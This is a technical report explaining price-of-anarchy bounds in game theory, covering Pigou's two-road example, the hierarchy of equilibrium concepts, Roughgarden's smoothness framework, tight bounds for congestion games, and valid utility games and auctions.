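# Price-of-anarchy bounds for outcomes reached by learning, and the social objective they require

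## Games, equilibria and the price-of-anarchy ratio

In game theory, the price of anarchy measures how much a group can lose when its members each pursue their own interest without coordination. It is the cost of the worst outcome that self-interested players could settle into, divided by the cost of the best outcome that a planner with full control could impose. Computer scientists introduced it in 1999 to study internet traffic, and researchers have since applied it to road networks, auctions and the sharing of machines and bandwidth. A ratio of 1 means that central control would gain nothing, while a ratio of 2 means that the cost without it may be twice as high as necessary.

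### Costs, outcomes and the social objective

A game has $k$ players, and each player $i$ has a set of strategies $S_i$. A strategy profile, or outcome, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_k)$ lists one strategy for each player, and $C_i(s)$ is player $i$'s cost under $s$. Each player's cost depends on the whole profile, so choosing a best strategy requires some expectation of what the others will do. The notation $(s'_i, s_{-i})$ means the profile $s$ with player $i$'s strategy replaced by $s'_i$.

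The game itself says only what each player pays. To rank whole outcomes, someone has to add a social objective, a function that gives each outcome a single score. Most of the literature uses the sum of the players' costs,

$$C(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} C_i(s),$$

and some of it uses the highest cost that any one player bears. The social optimum $s^*$ is the outcome with the best score, whether or not the players would stay there.

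In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007), two players each incur a cost of 4 if both act selfishly and 2 if both cooperate, yet selfish play is the only stable outcome. Both players prefer the cooperative outcome, so we can tell that selfish play is inefficient without a social objective. To measure how inefficient it is, we can sum the players' costs, which gives 8 for selfish play and 4 for cooperation, a ratio of 2. Roughgarden and Tardos reserve this step for applications where costs have a concrete meaning, such as money or delay. Where a cost only records which outcomes a player prefers, they think a qualitative judgment is more appropriate.

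### The ratio and its conventions

A pure Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which no player gains by deviating alone. In symbols, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $s'_i$,

$$C_i(s) \le C_i(s'_i, s_{-i}).$$

Given a set of equilibria $\mathrm{Eq}(G)$ for a game $G$, the price of anarchy is

$$\mathrm{PoA}(G) = \frac{\max_{s \in \mathrm{Eq}(G)} C(s)}{C(s^*)}.$$

In some games players seek high payoffs instead of low costs, and the social objective is then a welfare $W(s)$ to maximise. Many authors put the equilibrium welfare in the numerator for these games and report a ratio of at most 1. This report uses the reciprocal, $W(s^*)/\min_{s} W(s)$, so that the price of anarchy is always at least 1 and a larger value is always worse.

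Roughgarden and Tardos give an example with payoffs. Several users bid for shares of a network link with capacity 1. Each receives a share proportional to their bid and pays that bid. One user values the whole link at 2, and each of the others values it at 1. Welfare is the summed value of the shares, before payments. The best allocation gives the whole link to the user who values it most, for a welfare of 2. But that user does better by bidding less and giving up some of the link. In equilibrium with $n$ users, their share is $n/(2n-1)$. With two users, the equilibrium welfare is 5/3 and the price of anarchy is 6/5. As $n$ grows, welfare falls towards 3/2 and the ratio rises towards 4/3.

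The ratio also requires at least one equilibrium and a positive optimal cost. When the optimal cost is zero, Roughgarden and Tardos count 0/0 as 1 and any positive cost over 0 as infinite. *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition*, a 2026 study of planning games, leaves 0/0 undefined. The choice of convention rarely matters, but it can change the reported worst case for a collection of games when some of them have an optimal cost of zero.

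### Pigou's two roads

In the standard example, one unit of traffic can take either of two roads to the same destination. The wide road takes time 1 however many drivers use it. The narrow road takes time $x$, where $x$ is the share of the traffic on it. Each driver is a negligible share of the traffic, so one driver switching roads leaves $x$ unchanged.

If some drivers are on the wide road, then $x$ is below 1, and each of them would save time by switching to the narrow road. In the only equilibrium, therefore, all drivers use the narrow road, where $x = 1$ and the trip takes time 1. A driver who switched back to the wide road would also take time 1 and gain nothing.

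A planner who wants to minimise the average travel time looks at the function

$$f(x) = x \cdot x + (1-x)\cdot 1 = 1 - x + x^2.$$

The derivative of $f$, $2x - 1$, is zero at $x = 1/2$, where $f$ equals 3/4. Half the drivers take the wide road, with a travel time of 1, and the other half take the narrow road, with a travel time of 1/2. The price of anarchy is $1/(3/4) = 4/3$. Nobody is worse off at this optimum than at the equilibrium, but it would not last without enforcement, since any driver on the wide road could halve their travel time by switching to the narrow road.

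The gap arises because drivers ignore the delay they impose on others. Total travel time on the narrow road is $x^2$, so a little extra traffic raises it at the rate $2x$. The new drivers bear $x$ of this themselves and impose the other $x$ on those already there. A driver therefore compares $x$ with 1, while the planner compares $2x$ with 1. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, state the general relation, which goes back to traffic research of the 1950s. If a road takes time $\ell(x)$, its marginal social cost is $\ell(x) + x\,\ell'(x)$. Provided total travel time on each road is a convex function of its traffic, the optimal traffic pattern is the equilibrium that drivers would reach if they faced those marginal costs. In this example, a toll worth 1/2 on the narrow road would produce the optimal pattern.

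The economist Arthur Pigou described two such roads in *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920, without any numbers. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) reproduces the whole passage. Left to itself, traffic makes the two roads equally troublesome, but moving a few carts from one to the other might greatly help those who stay on the first road and only slightly harm those on the second. Pigou used the roads to argue that a competitive industry with diminishing returns produces too much, not to discuss congestion policy. Allyn Young and Frank Knight successfully attacked that claim. Pigou dropped the example from later editions, and transport economists took it up again in the 1950s.

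### From one game to a class of games

A planner rarely knows the exact game, so most theorems cover a whole class $\mathcal{G}$. The price of anarchy of a class is the supremum over its members,

$$\mathrm{PoA}(\mathcal{G}) = \sup_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \mathrm{PoA}(G),$$

the smallest number that no game in the class exceeds. (A supremum is needed because the games may come arbitrarily close to a value that none of them attains.) One bad game is enough to show that this number is large. Showing that it is small takes a proof that covers every game in the class.

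For traffic made up of negligible drivers, Roughgarden and Tardos proved that in every network whose travel times have the form $ax + b$, with $a$ and $b$ nonnegative, the total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum. Pigou's example reaches this ratio with only two parallel roads, so the bound is exact, and no network of this kind, however large, has a higher ratio.

The ratio depends on how travel time grows with traffic. Suppose the narrow road takes time $x^d$ instead of $x$. At equilibrium all drivers still take it, and each has a travel time of 1. The planner now minimises the average travel time, $1 - x + x^{d+1}$, by putting a share $(d+1)^{-1/d}$ of the traffic on the narrow road. For $d = 10$ that share is about 79 per cent, the average travel time is about 0.28 and the ratio is about 3.5. As $d$ grows, diverting a tiny share of the traffic is enough to bring the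 narrow road's travel time close to zero, so the optimal average tends to zero and the ratio grows without limit.

The most heavily studied class with finitely many players is that of congestion games, which Rosenthal defined in 1973. A congestion game has a set $E$ of resources, and each strategy is a subset of $E$. If $x_e$ players use resource $e$, each of them pays $c_e(x_e)$ for it, where $c_e$ is nonnegative and never falls as the load rises. Player $i$ pays the total over the resources they chose:

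$$C_i(s) = \sum_{e \in s_i} c_e(x_e), \qquad C(s) = \sum_{e \in E} x_e\, c_e(x_e).$$

In a road network, the resources are stretches of road and a strategy is a route. Every congestion game has at least one pure Nash equilibrium, so there is always an equilibrium to use in the ratio.

Bounds for congestion games also depend on exactly which cost functions the class allows. The usual "affine" costs are $ax + b$ with $a$ and $b$ nonnegative. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that the price of anarchy becomes unbounded if the class allows every affine cost that stays strictly positive, including those with a negative coefficient. Such costs can grow by a large factor when a user is added. For example, a resource with cost $x - 0.99$ costs a lone user 0.01 but costs two users 1.01 each.

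Computing the ratio for many individual games does not establish a bound for the whole class. *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (2026) calculated the pure price of anarchy for 88 games with a positive optimum and found a maximum of 5, in a game with four travellers where the optimum costs 2 and the worst equilibrium costs 10. It also gave a computer-checked proof that the ratio has no finite bound under the kind of costs it allows, since for any number $K$ there is a game with an equilibrium more than $K$ times as costly as its optimum.

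### Four kinds of equilibrium

So far, "equilibrium" has meant a pure equilibrium, in which every player settles on a single strategy. Some games have no pure equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, at least one player could always do better by switching. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) also uses three broader notions of equilibrium. Each describes a probability distribution $\sigma$ over outcomes, and the social cost is the expected cost under $\sigma$.

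In a mixed Nash equilibrium each player draws a strategy at random, independently of the others, and no player can lower their expected cost by switching to another strategy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[C_i(s)] \le \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[C_i(s'_i, s_{-i})] \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } s'_i .$$

Every finite game has at least one.

A correlated equilibrium drops the independence. One can picture a mediator who draws a whole outcome $s$ from a publicly known distribution and privately recommends $s_i$ to each player $i$. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if following the recommendation is always a best choice for a player who has heard it and expects the others to follow theirs:

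$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[C_i(s) \mid s_i] \le \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[C_i(s'_i, s_{-i}) \mid s_i] \quad \text{for every } i,\ s_i \text{ and } s'_i .$$

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker requirement than a correlated equilibrium. Players must decide whether to follow the mediator's recommendation or commit to one fixed strategy before they hear the recommendation, and no player gains by committing. The inequality is the same as for mixed equilibria, except that $\sigma$ can be any distribution over outcomes, however the players' choices are correlated. This equilibrium matters most for learning because players who have no regret about their past play, in a formal sense, generate coarse correlated equilibria over time.

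Every pure equilibrium is mixed, every mixed equilibrium is correlated, and every correlated equilibrium is coarse correlated. A pure equilibrium is a mixed one in which every player puts probability 1 on a single strategy. In a mixed equilibrium, every strategy that a player uses with positive probability must be a best response to the others, because otherwise the player could do better by dropping it. The players draw their strategies independently, so a player's own recommendation reveals nothing about anyone else's. Each recommendation therefore remains a best response, and the equilibrium is also correlated. Multiplying the inequality for a correlated equilibrium by the probability of the recommendation $s_i$ and summing over all recommendations removes the conditioning and gives the inequality for a coarse correlated equilibrium.

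The price of anarchy depends on the worst equilibrium, so it never falls as the definition of equilibrium widens. But a wider definition gives a more believable prediction, because its equilibria are easier to reach. Finding a mixed Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, whereas the correlated equilibria of a game are the solutions of a modest system of linear inequalities. Simple learning rules lead play towards the sets of correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.

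### Four players and six resources

Roughgarden uses a small congestion game to distinguish the four equilibrium concepts. Four players each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and the cost of a resource equals the number of players on it.

In a pure equilibrium, the four players occupy different resources and each has a cost of 1. No other assignment is stable, because if two players share a resource, at least three others are empty, and either player could move to one of them and reduce their cost from 2 to 1. The summed cost in equilibrium is 4, which is also the social optimum.

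Now suppose each player picks a resource uniformly at random. Each player adds 1 to their own cost and shares a resource with each of the three others with probability 1/6, so their expected cost is $1 + 3/6 = 3/2$. Switching to any fixed resource gives the same expected cost, so no player gains by deviating and this is a mixed equilibrium.

For a correlated equilibrium that is not mixed, the mediator draws uniformly among the outcomes in which one resource has two players and two other resources have one each. Two of the four players share a resource, so a player who hears a recommendation has a cost of 2 or 1 with equal probability, again 3/2 on average. The other three players put an expected load of 1/2 on the recommended resource and split the remaining 5/2 equally among the other five, which is 1/2 each, so switching to another resource also has an expected cost of 3/2. Independent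 draws could not produce this distribution, because they would sometimes put all four players on the same resource.

The last distribution further restricts the mediator to outcomes in which the occupied resources are exactly $\{0,2,4\}$ or exactly $\{1,3,5\}$. Each player's average cost is still 3/2. A player who commits in advance to resource 0 has an average cost of 2 when the even resources are in use, because one other player is on resource 0 on average, and a cost of 1 when the odd resources are in use. Each case occurs half the time, so the player's average cost is 3/2, committing gains nothing, and the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to use resource 2 learns that the odd resources are empty and can move to resource 3 at a cost of 1.

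No coarse correlated equilibrium of this game is worse than these. A player's expected cost in such an equilibrium is at most the expected cost of committing to any one resource, and hence at most the average of that cost over all six. Each of the three other players uses exactly one resource, so this average is $1 + 3/6 = 3/2$ for any distribution. With the sum of costs as the social objective, the price of anarchy is therefore 1 for pure equilibria and $6/4 = 3/2$ for each of the other three notions.

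### Where the idea came from, and what it presupposes

*Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed the ratio for users who share parallel network links, with the expected load on the busiest link as the social objective, and called it the coordination ratio. Computer scientists already used worst-case ratios to measure how much an algorithm loses by having limited computing power or by having to act before all its input has arrived. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted a similar measure for a lack of coordination. Researchers already knew that selfish behaviour can be inefficient, but earlier work had mostly compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, whereas Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the worst. Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in 2001, and the abstract of a later journal version of *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou,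 2009) adopted it.

Defining a price-of-anarchy ratio requires a set of outcomes that the players may reach, a rule for picking one when the set contains several, and a social objective. The description of the game does not specify any of these.

Which outcomes count as reachable depends on an assumption about how players behave, and the six-resource game shows how much the ratio can depend on that assumption. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) keeps the usual price of anarchy but adds a "Price of Learning", which measures inefficiency at each moment $t$ from the expected cost of the players' current behaviour, whether or not they have reached an equilibrium.

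The price of anarchy is defined by the worst outcome in the set, so the analyst doesn't have to predict which equilibrium will occur. The price of stability uses the best outcome instead. The two measures are equal in Pigou's example because there is only one equilibrium. They differ for the mixed equilibria of the six-resource game, which include the pure equilibria, with a cost of 4, and uniform random choice, with a cost of 6.

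The 4/3 in Pigou's example depends on using average travel time as the social objective. Suppose the planner instead wants to minimize the longest travel time of any driver. That time is 1 if anyone uses the wide road, and it is also 1 if everyone uses the narrow road. Every division of the traffic is therefore optimal, and the price of anarchy is 1.

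## How a worst-case bound is proved: the smoothness inequality

An upper bound on the price of anarchy has to hold for every equilibrium of every game in a class, and nobody can list them all. Many proofs instead rely on how each player would fare if they alone switched to their strategy in the optimum. Roughgarden identified the inequality that these proofs use and called the games that satisfy it smooth.

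### The inequality and the three-line proof

Take a game whose social cost is the sum of the players' costs (the method relies on that choice of objective), and two of its outcomes, $s$ and $s^*$. Let each player in turn switch from their strategy in $s$ to their strategy in $s^*$ while everyone else stays put, and add up what the switching players would pay. The game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes,

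$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s).$$

The left-hand side involves $k$ different outcomes, one for each player's switch, and none of them has to occur in play. When $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are small, the other players' choices can do only limited harm to any one player.

Now let $s$ be a pure Nash equilibrium and $s^*$ the social optimum, with $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu < 1$. Then

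$$\begin{aligned} C(s) &= \sum_{i} C_i(s) && \text{(definition)} \\ &\le \sum_{i} C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) && \text{(equilibrium)} \\ &\le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s) && \text{(smoothness)}. \end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition of the social cost. The second applies the equilibrium condition once to each player: nobody gains by switching alone, so in particular player $i$ does not gain by switching to $s^*_i$. Players need not know what the optimum is, because the condition covers every alternative strategy they have. The third line is smoothness. Subtracting $\mu\,C(s)$ from both sides and dividing by $1-\mu$ gives

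$$C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(s^*).$$

After the second line, the proof does not use the fact that $s$ is an equilibrium. A proof for pure equilibria alone could use that fact again, with other deviations chosen to suit the particular equilibrium, and might give a better bound. A smoothness proof does not do this because its third line must hold at every outcome $s$. This requirement lets the bound carry over to players who learn by repeated play. The bound is also meaningful for games that may have no pure equilibrium, such as congestion games in which some players add more load than others.

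A game is usually smooth for many pairs $(\lambda,\mu)$. Roughgarden defines the robust price of anarchy as the best bound these pairs give, which is the infimum of $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ over all valid pairs with $\mu<1$.

The definition requires slightly more than is necessary for the proof. The first line of the proof still holds if the social cost is at most the sum of the players' costs, and the inequality has to hold only for a single optimal outcome $s^*$ paired with every outcome $s$.

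### Congestion games with affine costs

For congestion games in which each resource costs $ax+b$, with $a$ and $b$ nonnegative, smoothness comes down to a fact about whole numbers. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, observed that all nonnegative integers $y$ and $z$ satisfy

$$y(z+1) \le \tfrac{5}{3}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}z^2.$$

To check this inequality, we multiply by 3 and collect terms, which gives $5y^2 + z^2 - 3yz - 3y \ge 0$. For $y=0$ the left-hand side is $z^2$. For $y=1$ it is $(z-1)(z-2)$, which is zero at 1 and 2 and positive at every other integer. For $y \ge 2$ its minimum over $z$, at $z = 3y/2$, is $\tfrac{11}{4}y^2 - 3y$, which is positive. The restriction to whole numbers is necessary because the inequality fails at $y=1$ and $z=3/2$.

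Let $y$ be the load on a resource in $s^*$ and $z$ its load in $s$. Multiplying the inequality by $a$ and adding $by \le \tfrac53 by + \tfrac13 bz$ gives

$$\bigl(a(z+1)+b\bigr)\,y \;\le\; \tfrac53\,(ay+b)\,y + \tfrac13\,(az+b)\,z.$$

The added term needs $b \ge 0$, and with negative intercepts the argument breaks down.

The last step is to add up over resources. Write $x_e$ for the load on resource $e$ in $s$ and $x^*_e$ for its load in $s^*$. When player $i$ alone switches to $s^*_i$, each resource in $s^*_i$ carries at most one more player than it did in $s$, so player $i$ pays at most $a_e(x_e+1)+b_e$ for it. Resource $e$ appears in exactly $x^*_e$ of these hypothetical switches. Hence

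$$\sum_i C_i(s^*_i,s_{-i}) \le \sum_{e}\bigl(a_e(x_e+1)+b_e\bigr)x^*_e \le \tfrac53\,C(s^*) + \tfrac13\,C(s).$$

Every such game is therefore $(5/3, 1/3)$-smooth, and its price of anarchy is at most $(5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2$, however many players and resources it has. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein proved the same bound independently in the same year.

The values $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$ give the smallest possible bound $\lambda/(1-\mu)$. When a resource's cost equals its load, $\lambda$ and $\mu$ must satisfy $y(z+1) \le \lambda y^2 + \mu z^2$ for all loads $y$ and $z$. The loads $y=1, z=1$ require $\lambda + \mu \ge 2$, and the loads $y=1, z=2$ require $\lambda + 4\mu \ge 3$. If $\mu$ is below 1/3, the second condition is stricter, and themallest bound it allows is $4 - 1/(1-\mu)$, which falls as $\mu$ rises. If $\mu$ is above 1/3, the first condition is stricter, and the smallest bound it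 allows is $1 + 1/(1-\mu)$, which rises with $\mu$. The bound is therefore smallest at $\mu = 1/3$, where both conditions give $\lambda \ge 5/3$.

When each driver is negligible, the same proof works without the "+1", because one driver's switch adds no load. The inequality becomes $yz \le y^2 + \tfrac14 z^2$, which holds for all real $y$ and $z$ because $(y - z/2)^2 \ge 0$. So $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 1/4$, which gives a bound of 4/3, the same ratio as in Pigou's two-road example. The earlier bound of 5/2 is larger because each player there is large enough to affect the load.

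Roughgarden draws two more results from the same parameters. The first allows players to tolerate small losses, so that each player's cost is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times what it would be under any alternative strategy. The second line of the proof then gains a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, and for affine costs the bound becomes $(5+5\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$ when $\varepsilon<2$, or about 2.9 for a tolerance of 10 per cent. The second result compares the equilibrium with the optimum for a doubled population, in which two identical copies replace each player. Each equilibrium player now has two hypothetical switches, one to the optimal strategy of each copy. For affine costs, summing over all players and switches gives $2C(s) \le \tfrac53 \hat C + \tfrac13 C(s)$, where $\hat C$ is the optimal cost for the doubled population. Hence $C(s) \le \hat C$, which means that the equilibrium cost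 is at most the optimal cost for twice as many players.

### A three-player game that attains 5/2

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also showed that 5/2 is the best possible bound. Their example is a game with three players and six resources, $h_1, h_2, h_3$ and $g_1, g_2, g_3$. The cost of each resource equals its load. Player $i$ chooses between a small set, $\{h_i, g_i\}$, and a large one, $\{g_{i+1}, h_{i-1}, h_{i+1}\}$. Indices wrap around, so 4 means 1 and 0 means 3.

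If every player takes the small set, each resource has one user and each player's cost is 2. No outcome has a lower cost, since every strategy contains at least two resources and each resource adds at least 1 to the cost of a player who uses it.

If everyone takes the large set, each $g$ resource has one user and each $h$ resource has two. Player 1's cost is 1 on $g_2$ and 2 on each of $h_2$ and $h_3$, for a total of 5. If player 1 switches to $\{h_1, g_1\}$, $h_1$ costs 3 because players 2 and 3 are already on it, and $g_1$ costs 2 because player 3 is already on it. The total is still 5, so player 1 gains nothing by switching. By symmetry, neither do the others, so this is an equilibrium. The summed cost is 15 and the optimum is 6, which gives a ratio of 5/2.

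The loads in this game are those at which the integer inequality holds with equality. The $g$ resources have one user at both the optimum and the equilibrium, and the $h$ resources have one user at the optimum and two at the equilibrium. The construction needs both kinds because a player at equilibrium would rather leave a bundle of only $h$ resources, while with only $g$ resources the equilibrium would cost no more than the optimum. With equal numbers of each, the player is indifferent between staying and leaving.

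That indifference follows from the three-line proof. If an equilibrium attains the bound $\lambda/(1-\mu)$, every line of the proof must hold with equality, so the players' equilibrium costs add up to the same total as their costs after switching. Since no single player gains by switching, none can lose either, and each is exactly indifferent. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, proved that the same holds in congestion games with tolls, where players respond to prices that the social cost leaves out. They conclude that worst-case equilibria are probably rare, because costs have to be finely tuned to produce them, and learning players may drift away from such an equilibrium.

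But equilibria that are almost as bad exist without such tuning. If each $g$ resource costs 1.1 times its load, each player pays 5.1 in the bad equilibrium, would pay 5.2 by deviating, and pays 2.1 in the optimum. Every player strictly prefers to stay, and the ratio is still about 2.43. More generally, suppose the players' switches to the optimum would raise their summed costs by a fraction $S$ of the equilibrium cost. The three-line proof then gives the bound $\lambda/(1-\mu+S)$, which Seaton and Brown published in 2023. The modified game attains this bound exactly. For some larger values of $S$, Hill and colleagues obtain lower bounds by linear programming.

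The three-player game extends to any larger number of players with the same ratio, and for two players the exact worst-case ratio is 2. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found that the worst-case ratio falls to $(5n-2)/(2n+1)$ when all $n$ players choose from the same list of strategies. This is 13/7 for three players and approaches 5/2 as $n$ grows. Their worst-case examples for this formula were not road networks, and they left open whether a network could reach the same ratio. Correa, de Jong and colleagues later showed that one can.

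### Payoffs and valid utility games

When players seek high payoffs $\Pi_i$ and the social objective is a welfare $W$, the inequality points the other way:

$$\sum_i \Pi_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) \ge \lambda\, W(s^*) - \mu\, W(s).$$

Provided the payoffs never add up to more than the welfare, a pure equilibrium satisfies

$$W(s) \ge \sum_i \Pi_i(s) \ge \sum_i \Pi_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) \ge \lambda\, W(s^*) - \mu\, W(s),$$

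so the price of anarchy, $W(s^*)/W(s)$, is at most $(1+\mu)/\lambda$. Adding up payoffs in this way presupposes a common unit, and *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) develops a multiplicative version for cases without one.

The best-known application is to the valid utility games that Adrian Vetta defined in 2002. Suppose several firms open shops, and each firm's strategy is a set of locations. Welfare $V$ depends only on which locations have a shop. It never falls when someone adds a location, and it is submodular, which means that a new location adds less (or no more) when there are already more shops. The game is valid if it meets two conditions:

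- each firm's payoff is at least the welfare that would be lost if the firm withdrew;
- the firms' payoffs together are at most the total welfare.

Now start from the locations in $s$ and add the firms' locations in $s^*$ one firm at a time. Let $Z_i$ be the set after firm $i$'s turn, so that $Z_0$ holds only the locations in $s$. If firm $i$ alone switches from $s_i$ to $s^*_i$, its payoff is at least the welfare it adds to the other firms' shops, by the condition on withdrawal. Those shops all belong to $Z_{i-1}$, so by submodularity the firm adds at least as much to them as it would add to $Z_{i-1}$. Therefore

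$$\sum_i \Pi_i(s^*_i,s_{-i}) \ge \sum_i \bigl[V(Z_i) - V(Z_{i-1})\bigr] = V(Z_k) - V(Z_0) \ge W(s^*) - W(s).$$

The sum telescopes, and the last step holds because $Z_k$ contains every location in $s^*$. The game is therefore $(1,1)$-smooth, so its price of anarchy is at most 2 and every equilibrium has at least half of the optimal welfare.

In an example adapted from Roughgarden, the ratio of optimal welfare to equilibrium welfare approaches 2 as the number of players $k$ grows. There are $k$ resources. Resource 1 is worth $k$, split equally among its users, and every other resource is worth 1. Player 1 can use only resource 1, and each other player can use either resource 1 or a resource of their own. At the optimum, each player uses a different resource, and welfare is $k + (k-1) = 2k-1$. If all players use resource 1, each receives 1, and switching would also give 1. This is an equilibrium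 with welfare $k$, so the ratio is $2 - 1/k$.

The players in this example do badly because their contributions overlap completely. Once one of them is on resource 1, the others add nothing there. Vetta's sharper bound takes the degree of overlap into account. *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (Liu, Chong and Pezeshki, 2016) restates it in terms of the curvature $c$, the largest fraction by which a player's contribution can shrink when the other players' strategies and the optimal strategies are already in place. The price of anarchy is then at most $1+c$. With $c=0$ there is no overlap and every equilibrium is optimal, while $c=1$ gives the earlier bound of 2.

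In *Bounding Inefficiency of Equilibria in Continuous Actions Games using Submodularity and Curvature*, Sessa, Kamgarpour and Krause proved a bound of the same form for strategies that vary continuously, such as how much of an advertising budget to spend on each channel. Their bound also covers coarse correlated equilibria. For welfare functions that are only roughly submodular, they proved a bound of $(1+\eta)/\eta$, where $\eta$ is at most 1 and measures how close the function is to being submodular.

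Auctions show why it helps to require the inequality for only one optimum. Suppose bidders compete for several goods at once, each sold separately to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. Their valuations are submodular, and nobody bids more in total for any set of goods than the set is worth to them. Welfare is the total value of the goods to their winners, without subtracting what they pay the seller.

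The $(1,1)$ inequality does not hold for every pair of bid profiles. Roughgarden gives a case with one good and two bidders, who value it at 1 and 2. In $s^*$ they bid 0 and 1/3, so the second bidder wins and welfare is 2. In $s$ they bid 1 and 2/3, so the first bidder wins and welfare is 1. If either bidder alone switches from $s$ to their bid in $s^*$, that bidder loses and gets nothing, so the left-hand side is 0 while the right-hand side is 1.

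The inequality does hold for a better choice of optimal bids. Each bidder goes through the goods that the highest-welfare allocation assigns to them and bids, for each one, the value it adds to those before it. A bidder who switches to these bids gets at least the value of their optimal goods minus the highest bids that stood on those goods. Summed over all bidders, the subtracted bids are those of the current winners. Winners never bid more than their goods are worth to them, so the total is at most $W(s)$. This gives the $(1,1)$ inequality and a price of anarchy of at most 2, a result that Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira first proved. The same parameters appear in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), for a game in which the players choose among ranking technologies.

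### Tight classes

Since a smoothness proof uses so little of the equilibrium condition, one might expect its bounds to be loose. For affine congestion games they are not, as the three-player game attains 5/2 with a pure equilibrium. Roughgarden calls a class of games $\mathcal G$ tight when this happens in general, that is, when

$$\sup_{G}\, \mathrm{PoA}_{\text{pure}}(G) \;=\; \inf_{(\lambda,\mu)} \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}.$$

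The supremum runs over the games in $\mathcal G$ that have a pure equilibrium, and the infimum over the pairs for which every game in $\mathcal G$ is smooth. The three-line proof shows that the left-hand side never exceeds the right-hand side. In a tight class the two sides are equal, so no argument about pure equilibria can give a smaller bound for the whole class. The worst case is then the same for pure, mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.

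The ratio in an individual game can still depend on the kind of equilibrium. The six-resource game of the previous section has affine costs, but its ratio is lower for pure equilibria than for the other three kinds.

Roughgarden's main theorem about congestion games is that they are tight for any set of nonnegative, nondecreasing cost functions whatever. The proof generalises the calculation that produced 5/3 and 1/3. For a cost function $c$, smoothness follows if every pair of loads satisfies

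$$c(z+1)\,y \le \lambda\, c(y)\,y + \mu\, c(z)\,z.$$

Each choice of $c$, $y$ and $z$ rules out the part of the $(\lambda,\mu)$ plane on one side of a straight line. Typically, the best remaining point lies where two of these lines cross. Those two lines specify two cost functions and two pairs of loads, which can be used to build a game with an inefficient equilibrium. The game's resources form two rings, one for each line. On each ring, every player uses one run of neighbouring resources in the equilibrium and another in the optimum. The three-player game is the simplest example, with the $g$ resources as one ring and the $h$ resources as the other.

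The bound can be large. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found that for polynomial costs of degree $p$ with nonnegative coefficients, it grows like $p$ raised to a power proportional to $p$. It does not depend on the number of players.

Linear programming can also find the exact worst case for a fixed number of players. Hill and colleagues explain that it is enough to consider games in which each player has two strategies, one for the equilibrium and one for the optimum, because removing the others changes neither outcome. The program fixes the equilibrium cost at 1 and minimizes the optimal cost, subject to the constraint that no player gains by switching from the equilibrium. This also works with tolls, but the number of variables in their version grows exponentially with the number of players.

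### Games without a smoothness proof

In the network creation game of Fabrikant and colleagues (2003), each player is a point in a network and can buy links to other points at a fixed price. A player's cost is the price of their links plus their distances to everyone else, and it is infinite if the network is disconnected. A two-player example shows that this game is not smooth. In $s$, player 1 buys the link between them, and in $s^*$, player 2 buys it. Both outcomes have the same finite cost. But if player 1 alone switches to their strategy in $s^*$, nobody buys the link and the cost is infinite, so no finite $\lambda$ and $\mu$ can satisfy the inequality.

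Researchers have also bounded the price of anarchy of these games using deviations that depend on what the other players do at the equilibrium. Such bounds do not extend to coarse correlated equilibria in the same way, because in most models of this kind the worst coarse correlated equilibrium is strictly worse than the worst pure equilibrium.

The bounds are also less complete than those for congestion games. When players care about their distance from the farthest point, the ratio was known to be at most $2^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}$ with $n$ players, which grows more slowly than any power of $n$, and it was known to be constant for many link prices. *The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game* (Schlegel, 2026) showed that it is not constant at a link price of 1. OpenAI's GPT Astra model found the proof, and Schlegel verified it. The proof constructs a sequence of equilibrium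 networks. In each network, every player is at the same distance $R$ from the farthest point, so distance costs alone total $nR$. A star, with one player linked to all the others, costs only $3n-2$. The ratio therefore exceeds $R/3$, and $R$ grows without limit along the sequence. As in the three-player game, the equilibria depend on indifference, since some players could buy a link for 1 and shorten their longest distance by exactly 1. It remains open whether the ratio is also unbounded when players care about the sum of their distances.

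Parallel links with affine costs are a subtler case, because these games are congestion games and therefore smooth. Each player picks one link from the same set. The worst ratio for pure equilibria is exactly 4/3. Two players can reach this ratio when one link has a cost equal to its load and the other always has a cost of 2. If both use the first link, each has a cost of 2 and neither gains by moving. Their total cost is then 4, whereas it would be 3 if they used different links.

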